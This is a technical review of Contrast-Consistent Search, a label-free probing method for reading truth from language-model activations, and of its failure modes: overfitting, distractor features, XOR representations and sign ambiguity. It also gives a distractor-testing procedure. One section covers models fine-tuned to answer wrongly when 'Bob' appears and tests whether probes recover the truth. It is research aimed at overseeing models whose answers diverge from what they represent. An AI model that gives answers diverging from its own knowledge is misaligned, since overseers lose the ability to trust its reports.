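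Real experiments are often in this regime. The activations CCS uses have 1,024 dimensions in UnifiedQA, 4,096 in GPT-J and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. The original training sets had 600 questions, or 300 for COPA. When each template has its own means subtracted, the activations from t templates with n questions each span at most 2t(n − 1) dimensions.

| Training data | Dimensions that guarantee a fit | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
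|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, one template | 598 | yes | yes | yes |
| 600 questions, one template | 1,198 | no | yes | yes |
| 600 questions, nine templates | 10,782 | no | no | no |

A "no" in this table is limited protection, because the probe can still fit most labelings when it is not guaranteed to fit all of them. With 600 pairs in 1,024 dimensions, for example, perfect consistency requires every midpoint to have a score of zero, which imposes 599 conditions on θ and leaves 425 dimensions free. By a standard counting theorem, a linear classifier through the origin can produce half of all labelings of N points when it has N/2 dimensions, and nearly all of them when it has clearly more. Here N/2 is 300, so 425 dimensions are enough to fit nearly all labelings.

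Nine templates give 5,391 conditions. That is too many for 4,096 dimensions to satisfy, while 8,192 dimensions would leave 2,801 free, just over half the number of pairs (5,400). These counts treat the nine versions of a question as unrelated. If a question's normalized activations are much the same in every template, the extra versions add few new conditions, and the true requirement falls back toward 1,198.

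Roger attributed the test losses above 0.2 to severe overfitting and recommended more data or more regularization. Burns replied that the split between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, because the training set can include the questions of interest. Another commenter objected that most papers on unsupervised learning have a test set.

The counting argument supports the objection, at least as far as the loss is concerned. If the probe could have fitted either answer to a training question equally well, a low loss is no reason to believe the answer it gave. That answer may well be right, but if so, it is because of whatever led training to that solution.

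### Directions along which the data barely vary

With 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the training activations span at most 198 dimensions. The remaining 3,898 form the null space, where the training data do not vary. A θ entirely in the null space outputs 0.5 for every training text, so it can be detected by its confidence loss of 0.25.

A θ that lies partly in the null space is harder to notice. The training loss doesn't depend on that part, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Adam rescales the step for each coordinate and can push θ further into the null space. A random starting vector of length 1 has about 95% of its squared length in the null space. If the activations of new questions vary by about 1 in every direction, this part of θ adds a random term of magnitude about 1 to each new text's score. The original weight decay would shrink this part by only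 a tenth over 1,000 steps.

Nearly flat directions cause more trouble, because training can use them. Suppose the activations vary by only ±0.01 along some direction. A θ of length 300 along that direction turns these variations into scores of ±3, so the probe's outputs can be confident as well as consistent. Fitting a labeling that matches no strong feature of the activations generally requires a long θ, because the probe has to rely on small differences like these.

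Schouten and colleagues therefore say that in an ideal solution, the scores in each pair should sum to zero, θ should have a fixed length, and |θ·d| should exceed some minimum. The flat direction gives scores that sum to zero, but once the length of θ is fixed, its |θ·d| is below the minimum.

### How a few pairs can be enough

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size, and tested the probes on all of a dataset's templates. Accuracy improved with more pairs, but a small number was often enough. A single pair sometimes worked well, though results with one pair varied widely between datasets.

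The test favored the probe in two ways. For each model and dataset, the training pairs came from the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and finding that template requires labels. A single pair also can't provide the means needed for normalization, so these presumably came from the other unlabeled questions.

This result is compatible with the counting argument that one or two pairs place almost no restriction on θ. The counting argument concerns all the solutions that exist, while the result concerns the one that training finds. Gradient descent constructs θ from the training activations, and with a single pair the most useful component is that pair's displacement. In the simplest case, θ equals this displacement, and the probe gives a new question the same answer as the training question if their displacements point in broadly the same direction.

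Whether this works depends on how much of the displacement comes from truth. Suppose truth contributes a vector of fixed length whose direction reverses when the answer changes from "yes" to "no", and everything else adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of 4,096 coordinates. For more than one pair, let θ be the average displacement after reversing the displacements for the "no" questions. This assumes that training has sorted the pairs correctly.

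| Length of truth's contribution | Training pairs | Accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | over 99.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 65 |
| 5 | 64 | 99.6 |

The training loss can be almost zero in all three rows. A single pair is enough when truth accounts for most of the displacement, as it may for film reviews, but we can't determine from the loss whether that is the case.

Untrained probes are also a necessary baseline for probes trained on a few pairs. Roger found that random linear probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring used the better of the two readings of "true". Burns replied, fairly, that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth.

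But training doesn't always improve on a random probe. Fry and colleagues trained CCS on 600 examples, and it scored below the average of ten random probes in 8 of the 20 combinations. Some of the gaps are small, but the largest is on AG News with DeBERTa, where random probes averaged 65%, CCS got 50% and a supervised probe got 94%. Either memorizing the training pairs or learning some other feature would explain the 50% score.

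### Remedies

The first check is the loss on held-out questions, which requires no labels. If the training loss is 0.01 and the held-out loss is 0.25, the probe has overfitted to its training pairs. All versions of a question must go into the same part of the split. Otherwise, the held-out set will contain near-copies of training pairs, and its loss will be misleadingly low. A low held-out loss shows that the probe has found a contrast that generalizes to new pairs, but that contrast may not be truth.

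An easy control is to retrain the probe on mismatched pairs, made by keeping the x⁺ activations as they are and shuffling the x⁻ activations among the questions. The two texts in a pair no longer answer the same question, so there is little to learn. If the training loss still falls almost to zero, a low training loss on the real pairs is not evidence that the probe has learned anything.

Adding contrast pairs is the most direct remedy, and new questions help more than new templates for old ones. The published accuracy gains vary by model. When Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all ten datasets at once, mean accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 71.5%, with T0 gaining seven points and RoBERTa losing two.

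Reducing the number of dimensions also works if far fewer dimensions are kept than there are pairs, for instance the ten directions along which the displacements vary most. With 600 pairs and ten dimensions, only a tiny fraction of labelings can fit. Removing only the null space leaves 2n − 2 dimensions, and these are the dimensions that let every labeling fit.

Keeping only the top directions risks discarding the one that represents truth. Schouten and Bloem tested the top five directions one at a time at the period token. The first was the most accurate for translations and IMDB, the second for cities (97%) and Amazon reviews (92%), and the fourth for comparisons (94%). Keeping only the first would have discarded the most accurate direction for cities, Amazon reviews and comparisons, while keeping ten would have retained it for all five datasets.

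A penalty on the squared length of θ discourages the probe from using directions in which the activations barely vary. Reaching a score of 3 takes a length of 3 where the activations vary by ±1 and a length of 300 where they vary by ±0.01, so the penalty is 10,000 times larger in the low-variance direction. The penalty can't keep θ at zero, because near zero the loss falls in proportion to the length of θ, while the penalty grows only with its square.

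However, a strong penalty does keep the loss high. If the average displacement is 2 and the penalty is the squared length of θ, then with b = 0 the best θ has a length of about 0.12 and the loss stays at about 0.22, the same as for a useless probe. The answers don't depend on the length, so they may still be good. You can check this by multiplying the trained θ by a single constant, chosen to minimize the loss on a separate set of unlabeled questions. A single constant can't overfit hundreds of pairs, so if the loss then falls well below 0.20, the direction separates the two texts of most pairs.

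## Probes that fit a feature other than truth

A probe can separate the two texts in almost every pair, keep a low loss on new questions and still detect something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss never rules this out. They also wrote prompts on which CCS learned to detect a meaningless word or an invented person's opinion.

### Two theorems about the loss

Take any yes-no feature of the questions. It could be whether the right answer is "yes", whether the question mentions a river, or how a coin landed when someone tossed it for that question. Write h = 1 for questions with the feature and h = 0 for the others, and give a probe these outputs:

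p⁺ = h  p⁻ = 1 − h

The first theorem states that this probe has a loss of zero and that its answers are exactly h. The proof only requires putting the outputs into the formulas:

- The consistency loss is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0.
- The confidence loss is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0.
- The final average is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h.

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only come close to this.

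The second theorem covers probes with any outputs. Start with a trained probe and write down any list of answers you like. Where the probe already gives the listed answer, leave it alone. Where it doesn't, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The new probe gives every answer on the list, and its loss is the same as before:

- The quantity p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 changes sign, so its square stays the same.
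- The symmetric confidence loss uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The replacement only reorders these four numbers.
- The final average p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, which turns "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes". An exact tie at 0.5 is the only exception.

| Original outputs | Original answer | Listed answer | New outputs | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | yes | no | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.02 |
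| (0.3, 0.6) | no | no | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.10 |
| (0.05, 0.95) | no | yes | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.0025 |

The theorem needs the symmetric loss, because the original version gives the two pairs in the top row different losses.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem limits how the probe computes its outputs. A probe that follows a separate coin toss for each question would need a lookup table of all the questions, whereas a CCS probe has only the parameters θ and b. Farquhar and colleagues say that they have not proved that a linear probe can express an arbitrary feature or that training would find it.

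A linear probe can often fit a feature other than truth on the training questions, because it can fit nearly any labeling of a few hundred pairs in thousands of dimensions. The fit carries over to new questions only if the feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. If several features do, training tends to favor the most prominent one.

Laurito and colleagues show why. Let X and Y be the positions of x⁺ and x⁻ along some direction. Both average to zero after normalization, so

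variance of (X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The squares are large when the texts lie far from zero, which lowers the confidence loss. The last term raises the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which lowers the consistency loss. At a given length of θ, a more prominent contrast therefore usually has a lower loss.

The theorems therefore show that the loss alone can't explain CCS's successes, not that CCS fails. Success also depends on truth being prominent in a particular model's activations for a particular prompt.

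### How a word in both texts becomes a contrast

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Both texts in a pair had the same extra word, so it is not obvious how CCS could use it. A probe that detects only "Banana" gives both texts the same probability, so its loss can't fall below 0.20.

For a low loss, the probe must give a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low probability to the other two combinations. This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A linear probe can't compute it from the label word and the extra word alone. Suppose each word has its own coordinate, with a value of 1 or −1, and the probe gives these coordinates weights u and v. It would need

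u + v + b > 0 and −u − v + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0,

u − v + b < 0 and −u + v + b < 0, which add up to 2b < 0.

No b satisfies both. The probe can succeed only if the model also represents the combination along a direction of its own, as in the third coordinate here:

| End of text | Raw activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
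| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

Subtracting the means of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately removes the label word's coordinate. The third coordinate, which combines the label word with "Banana" or "Shed", remains because it already averages to zero within each group. A probe with its weight on this coordinate then outputs "yes" for every "Banana" question and "no" for every "Shed" question.

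Truth is also a combination of the label word and the review. A text ending in "positive" is true if the review is favorable, and one ending in "negative" is true if the review is unfavorable. A normalization that removed every such combination would therefore remove truth too.

The model doesn't need a dedicated mechanism for computing the combination. As with templates, the extra word only has to change how much the label word contributes, because subtracting pooled means then leaves some of that contribution in place.

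### Do models represent these combinations?

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to show that LLMs don't represent such XORs. The test used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not". The probes were almost perfectly accurate, even though a model has no obvious reason to track this. Variants with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed" gave the same result.

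Marks then shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect the name and the "not", but they were at most 75% accurate on the combination. A probe that computes an ordinary "or" would score the same, because "or" matches the exclusive or in three of the four cases. So the combination seems to come from something the model learned. The combination was also much less prominent than its parts. "Not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while the combination became visible only from about the sixth.

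Replies to the post report less clear results. One commenter tried a different model with 100,000 Amazon reviews and combined the name with the review's sentiment. Probes detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the combination. Another commenter found that probes on the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in training. Marks's original dataset was also small, with about 3,000 statements for activations of 5,120 dimensions, and some control probes scored well below 50%. Marks attributed these low scores to how the small dataset was split, and repeated the tests on 10,000 inputs as a check.

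Models seem to represent some of these combinations, though not necessarily all of them. CCS needs only the ones that involve the label word.

The displacements provide more direct evidence because the extra word should cancel in them. Laurito and colleagues still found that, after ordinary normalization, the first principal component of the displacements separated the prompts by random word rather than by sentiment. This separation could be partly an artifact, because they divided the two groups by separate standard deviations, which can stop shared content from canceling.

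### Random words and invented opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: Chinchilla-70B, which processes text from left to right; T5-11B; and Flan-T5-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and they reported all 50 instead of only the one with the lowest loss.

**Random words.** On film reviews with Chinchilla, CCS classified sentiment well with the ordinary prompt. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompt reduced its accuracy on sentiment to about 50%, and many of the probes detected which word had been added with 100% accuracy. PCA on the displacements and k-means, a clustering method, also separated the examples by the added word. On DBpedia topics, those two methods still identified the right answer, while CCS identified the right answer with some random seeds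 and the added word with others.

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on reviews with a prompt that introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. At every layer they tried in Chinchilla, CCS predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review.

**An implied opinion.** The prompt showed three worked examples in which Alice identified an album correctly but gave wrong answers about companies because she opposed capitalism. The probe then classified a new text that Alice hadn't commented on, which was about a company half of the time. Almost half of the Chinchilla probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies and the right answers for everything else. An ordinary failure would have lowered accuracy on both kinds of text. Farquhar and colleagues decided which side of the probe meant "true" using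 only the texts that weren't about companies, so that this difference would show up in the results.

The table compares the three models' CCS results.

| Added to the prompt | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, film reviews | Many probes learn the word | Similar, with lower accuracy | More resistant, but some probes learn the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | One mention is enough | One mention is enough | Takes several mentions, and results vary by seed |
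| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half the probes learn it | Mostly separates companies from other topics | High accuracy on the right topic |

Instruction tuning helped in all three experiments, but enough repetition overcame its effect. In the main test on Flan-T5-XXL, the prompt stated Alice's view five times in different words.

One weakness of these experiments is that they measure the supervised ceiling on the training data. A logistic regression with thousands of dimensions can fit almost any labels, so high training accuracy doesn't show that the right answer was still readable after the distraction was added. Laurito and colleagues used held-out data, and their ceilings on Mistral-7B were still far above CCS's accuracy, both with random words and with Alice's stated opinion, so CCS missed information that was available.

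Their replication supports the random-word result most strongly. In the test with Alice's stated opinion, most of the Mistral-7B probes were close to chance on sentiment, but only a few matched her opinion, so it had disrupted the search without becoming what the probes detected. On the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

The implied-opinion result did not replicate at all. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on companies, and none came close to 0%, the accuracy expected of a probe that followed Alice's opinion. This is all the more favorable to CCS because the prompt strongly affected the model's own answers. When Laurito and colleagues asked the models directly, accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. Most of the Mistral-7B probes still found the right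 topic, as CCS was meant to do. Laurito and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model represents Alice's view less clearly than a 70-billion-parameter one.

### Three wordings of the same question

In their next experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did not insert a rival feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked whether a given answer was true or false. One version of the prompt had only the question and answer. Another began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. The third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith.

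On Chinchilla, the plain version gave the lowest accuracy, and the gap was larger for PCA and k-means than for CCS. On T5-11B, accuracy was mostly at chance with every wording, and Flan-T5-XXL showed no consistent pattern.

Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their results on the dataset varied too much to interpret. Their results were clearer on a different set of claims, where the professor wording raised CCS's accuracy on Mistral-7B by ten points. The supervised ceiling stayed the same, so the extra instructions made truth easier for CCS to find without making more information about it available. Under direct prompting, the model's accuracy fell from 72% with the plain wording to 65% with the professor wording.

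This is a practical problem because choosing the best wording requires labels. A user without any has no principled reason to prefer the professor.

Text after the answer can also affect CCS. In *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, Roger added short suffixes to the contrast pairs. On GPT-J, a period made no difference, but "That's right!" made CCS much worse at the last layer without affecting logistic regression. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger recommends using intermediate layers in models like GPT-J because the last layer mostly predicts the next word.

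### Rival features that nobody planted

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, on Llama 3.1, and summarise it in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They first gave maths solutions features unrelated to correctness: an endorsement, a difference in punctuation or a change of tense. The endorsement was the most prominent and the tense the least, and performance fell for the most prominent features.

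They then used datasets that already had two features. The political statements in LIAR can be true or false, but they also lean left or right. Most of the methods, which included prompting as well as CCS and PCA, did well when the prompt asked about political leaning and badly when it asked about truth. On online comments, toxicity similarly interfered with detecting the other property the prompt asked for. Combining several PCA directions avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR but didn't solve the problem with the comments.

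These results are more worrying than those with "Banana" and "Shed", which no real dataset contains. Political claims are an obvious use for a truth probe, and the feature that competes with truth is inherent in such claims.

In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions on questions with no agreed answer. Ideally, a method would give confident predictions for the maths and uncertain ones for the politics. Some of the unsupervised methods instead learned to tell maths from politics.

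### Could one sort through the candidates?

Burns (2022) anticipated part of the problem in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, accepting that CCS may find "what a human would say" instead of what the model represents as true. Burns proposes finding every feature that behaves like truth and then choosing among them. Burns expects few candidates, because representing what Bill Gates would think of each sentence would not be useful to a model unless the prompt called for it. One to three further yes-no facts might be enough to identify the right candidate, and ten would be enough to distinguish among 1,024.

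Burns also suggests how to get one of those facts without labels. On questions that no human can answer, the "what a human would say" feature should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for a more knowledgeable model's own view should give one near 0% or 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that many features other than truth could satisfy the consistency loss. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency rules to the loss would not necessarily exclude them.

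The experiments don't settle this. All the Alice prompts draw attention to Alice, which is the exception Burns allowed for. "Banana" is a bigger problem for the proposal, because the list of candidates would also include features that have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. The suggested confidence test is also flawed because CCS outputs aren't calibrated, so an output near 50% doesn't reliably indicate uncertainty.

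It is also unclear whether any probe learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the stated-opinion experiment, the probe may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice or the two words differed. This feature is again an exclusive or, and it would give the same answers as a probe for Alice's opinion. Matching words can't explain the implied-opinion result, since Alice had not yet answered, but a combination of "this choice is right" and "this text is about a company" could explain it without any representation of Alice.

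### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by training 20 probes in sequence, with each probe's θ constrained to be perpendicular to those of all earlier probes. He used UnifiedQA and combined all the datasets that a supervised probe could classify well. The first probe had 92% accuracy, the second had 91%, and the twentieth was only slightly lower.

Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that choosing among their combinations would take at least 20 yes-no facts. Burns replied that the number of directions matters less than whether they classify texts differently. If all 20 directions sort the texts into true and false in roughly the same way, they are equivalent for practical purposes.

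A two-dimensional example supports Burns. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) for true texts and (−1, −1) for false ones. Probes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and both classify every text correctly, but they detect the same feature. Removing the first coordinate leaves the second probe working, whereas removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) makes both probes useless.

Roger's data look like this, since removing the direction between the average true and false texts made his probes useless too. The 20 probes therefore probably each captured part of the same direction. This means that deleting a CCS direction from the activations won't delete the information about truth, but it isn't evidence that CCS finds the wrong feature.

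### Models trained to be wrong about some things

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used fine-tuning rather than prompts that only have a model imagine Alice. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the models learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained 96 of these models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

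Mallen and colleagues mainly tested whether a probe trained on easy questions with Alice would still detect the truth on hard questions with Bob. They scored the probes on a scale where 0% is the AUROC of a probe that learned Bob's answers (53% on average) and 100% is the AUROC of a probe trained on the truth with Alice (87% on average). The last column of the table converts the scores back to AUROC.

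| Probe on contrast pairs | Training data | Share of gap recovered | AUROC (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | Alice, easy | 75% | 79% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% | 71% |
| PCA | Alice, easy | 54% | 71% |
| CCS | Everything | 15% | 58% |
| PCA | Everything | 36% | 65% |

The second row is encouraging because CCS detected much of the truth even where the model was trained to answer wrongly, and it rarely switched to Bob's answers. Supervised probes sometimes switched in later layers, so choosing the layer carefully mattered more for them.

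The fourth row is discouraging because the main advantage of CCS should be that it can train on all the data. With Alice's questions alone, the truth and the model's answer coincide. Adding Bob's questions makes them separate features, and the name can also combine with the label word, as "Banana" did. This probably explains the drop, though Mallen and colleagues didn't test it directly. In effect, CCS did best when someone had already selected the questions on which the model was reliable.

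Varying the prompt wording hurt CCS even more. On Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with one template but none of it with a mixture of ten or more. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the figure to 52%. Logistic regression on the same kind of pairs fell only from 87% to 83% with the mixture, so the activations still contained the information.

These results may understate or overstate what contrast pairs can do, because the probes read activations at the answer word and the models were never fine-tuned on text that continued that far.

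### Running a distractor test

Anyone can repeat the "Banana" experiment on their own probe. Most of it needs no truth labels because the experimenter decides which word each question gets.

1. **Add the distractor.** Split the questions at random into two equal groups. Give both texts of a pair the same extra word, and use a different word for each group. Run another version with a stated opinion, since a probe may resist one kind of distractor but not the other.

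2. **Train as usual.** Keep the layer, normalization and loss that you plan to use, and look at every seed. If a tenth of the seeds learn the distractor, 20 seeds still have a 12% chance of missing it.

3. **Measure agreement.** On held-out questions, count how often "yes" goes with one word and "no" with the other. Call this share D, and use 1 − D instead if it is larger. With 400 questions, a probe that ignores the word will exceed 55% only about one time in twenty.

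4. **Work out the best possible accuracy.** If the word matches the right answer on exactly half of the questions, the probe's accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − D. On the half where the word and the truth disagree, every answer that follows the word is wrong. A D of 0.93 therefore limits accuracy to 57%, whichever side means "true". A D of 0.55 allows up to 95%, so a low D does not show that the probe is accurate.

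5. **Swap the words.** Exchange the two words in the held-out prompts, keep the training means, and count how many answers change. This shows directly whether the word causes the answer. For a probe with a D of 0.93, about 86% of the answers should change.

6. **Check that truth is still readable.** Train a logistic regression on a few hundred easy labeled questions with the distractor present, and test it on others. If it succeeds where CCS fails, CCS has picked the wrong feature. If both fail, try another layer first.

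7. **Increase the dose.** Repeat the opinion two, three and up to seven times, as Farquhar and colleagues did. A probe that gives way only after five repetitions is safer than one that gives way after a single mention.

If the probe fails and the real data contain a similar feature, normalizing each group with its own means can remove that feature. Cluster normalization can sometimes find the groups automatically.

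The same agreement score can be computed for features already in the data, such as the text's length, topic, sentiment and political leaning, or the first word of the question. High agreement is less conclusive here because these features may be related to the right answer. Testing the probe on a few dozen questions where the feature and the right answer are unrelated, such as true and false claims from both political sides, can show which one it follows.

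## Deciding which side means true

A probe can perfectly separate true texts from false ones without showing which group is true, because the loss can be equally low whether the probe gives high outputs to the true texts or to the false ones.

### A probe and its reversed copy

Replacing a trained probe's θ and b with −θ and −b turns every score z into −z. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), every probability p becomes 1 − p. This is the replacement in Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem, applied to every question at once. It changes only the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 and the order of the four numbers in the symmetric confidence loss, so the total loss stays the same even though every answer changes.

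The theorem allows the answers to any set of questions to be flipped, though a linear probe may be unable to do this. It can always flip all the answers at once, by changing the sign of its parameters θ. Weight decay doesn't favor either solution, since θ and −θ have the same length. Which one training finds depends on the random starting weights.

Related methods have the same limitation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* takes the dominant direction of the differences dᵢ between the two activations in each pair. That direction depends only on the sum of the matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ. Swapping the two texts in a pair changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, which leaves the sum unchanged because (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ. The method therefore finds the same line through activation space whichever way the texts in each pair are ordered, and it doesn't indicate which end of the line is "true".

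### The original loss doesn't help

With the original confidence loss, a probe and its reversed copy can have different losses. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.05, while its reversal (0.1, 0.8) has a loss of 0.02. A lower loss does not establish that a copy's high outputs mean "true".

To see why this fails, write min and max for the smaller and larger of p⁺ and p⁻. Reversing the probe changes the confidence loss from min² to (1 − max)², and the difference factorizes:

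min² − (1 − max)² = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|)

For (0.9, 0.2), the difference in loss is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The second factor is never negative, so the reversed copy has a lower loss when the probabilities sum to more than one and a higher loss when they sum to less. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ changes neither factor, so the pair (0.2, 0.9), which gives the opposite answer, has the same difference in loss.

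The original loss favors a negative bias, which is compatible with either direction of θ. Suppose a pair has scores of 2 and −2 before the bias, and b = −0.2, so the final scores are 1.8 and −2.2. Reversing θ but keeping b gives −2.2 and 1.8, which leaves the loss unchanged but reverses the answer.

### Scoring under the better reading

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by computing test accuracy under both readings and reporting the higher number. Fry and colleagues did the same, and in 2026 Canavan and colleagues still chose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* points out that this takes one bit of information from the test labels.

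Choosing the better of the two readings raises measured accuracy only slightly on a large test set. A probe that guesses at random on n independent questions has an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n as a fraction. The better of its two readings has an average accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.4/√n. That is 52% for 400 questions, the size of most test sets in the original study, but 54% for 100 questions and 58% for 25.

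Choosing the layer on the test set adds to this advantage. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the best CCS accuracy across both readings and all layers. With 400 questions and 32 independent layers, coin tosses would average about 56% under this rule. Real layers resemble one another, so the advantage would be smaller. The paper reports CCS accuracy of 67% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 63% on TruthfulQA, and 53% on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. The Alpaca result is hard to distinguish from chance. The paper's own label-free method scored 77%, 91% and 68%, so CCS was 10 to 28 points worse even with favorable scoring.

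### Why untrained probes reach 64%

Random guessing is too weak a baseline for probes on real activations. In experiments by Fry and colleagues, untrained probes averaged 64%, compared with 71% for CCS. This table shows their results in percent, averaged over the four sets of activations.

| Dataset | Random probes | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 72 | 86 | 91 |
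| Amazon reviews | 71 | 86 | 93 |
| BoolQ | 62 | 67 | 82 |
| RTE | 58 | 64 | 73 |
| AG News | 57 | 54 | 95 |
| Mean | 64 | 71 | 87 |

Measured from 50%, CCS covers 57% of the distance to the supervised ceiling. Measured from the random probes, it covers only 31%.

Random probes do so well because their mistakes are correlated across questions. Truth shifts every displacement along the same line, in one direction when the answer is "yes" and in the other when it is "no". A random θ is almost never exactly perpendicular to that line, so the probe's output includes a little of the truth signal for every question. If that signal has the wrong sign, most of the probe's answers are wrong, and scoring under the better reading reverses every answer, so most become correct.

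We can estimate the size of the effect. Let T be the variance that truth contributes to the displacements and R the variance from everything else, spread evenly over D dimensions. Along a random θ of length 1, truth contributes ±t, where t is itself random with variance T/D, and the rest adds noise with variance R/D. The dimension D cancels when we compare the two. Averaging over t, and treating everything as normally distributed, gives

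average accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(T/R)

| Truth's share of displacement variance | Average accuracy of random probes (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 1% | 53 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 20% | 65 |
| 50% | 75 |

An average of 64% corresponds to a share of about 18%, and the 75% that Roger found on easy datasets corresponds to a share of half. These figures are rough because the other variance in real activations is not spread evenly.

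Such large shares are plausible because the two statements in a contrast pair are meant to differ only in the answer. Schouten and Bloem note that the contrasted feature is often one of the first principal components of the activations, especially at the answer word. High random-probe accuracy is therefore partly evidence that the pairs are good.

Burns replied to Roger that he doubted random probes would do this well on most models and datasets. The results from Fry and colleagues partly support him. On GPT-Neo, which generates text from left to right, random probes averaged only 56%, but CCS averaged 55%, so the training added nothing. On UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS averaged 83% and random probes 63%.

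### One sign or several

A single probe should need only one sign, because if high outputs mean "true" in one template, they should mean "true" in every template. Separately trained probes each need their own sign because they start from different random weights.

Choosing the sign more often than necessary can hide a serious failure. Suppose one probe gets 80% of the questions right in template A and 20% in template B. Its reported accuracy is 80% with a separate sign for each template, but 50% with one sign for both. The 50% figure is the right one for anyone who wants to use the probe on a new template without labels.

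The same concern applies to transfer between datasets. Burns and colleagues describe choosing which side means "true" for "a given test set", which suggests that they chose separately for each target dataset. If so, their transfer results show that the probe separates true answers from false ones in a new dataset, but not that the same side still means "true".

A truth direction's sign can reverse between affirmative and negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* fitted an axis to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The axis had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Choosing the sign separately for each set would turn 0.079 into 0.921 and make the axis appear to work well on both. A direction that combined the affirmative and negated truth directions reached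 0.954 on the negated statements without a sign change.

If you train a separate probe for each template, you can align their signs without labels, provided the templates contain the same questions. Two probes that are each 71% accurate with the correct sign and make independent mistakes agree on 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of questions if their signs match, and on 41% if they don't. With 400 questions, these rates are easy to tell apart. After you reverse the probes that disagree with the first on most questions, you only have to choose one sign for the whole set.

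### Using "and" and "or"

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to decide which side means true without using labels. If the probe tracks truth and puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, although we don't know which. Joining them with "and" must give a false statement, and joining them with "or" must give a true one. So the side where the probe puts the "and" statement is the false side.

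| Statement | Output if high means "true" | Output if high means "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sharks are mammals | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cats are mammals and sharks are mammals | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cats are mammals or sharks are mammals | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Someone who knows nothing about animals can determine the sign from the last two rows, using only the meaning of "and" and "or". They couldn't determine it from the first two rows alone, because each column there has one high and one low output.

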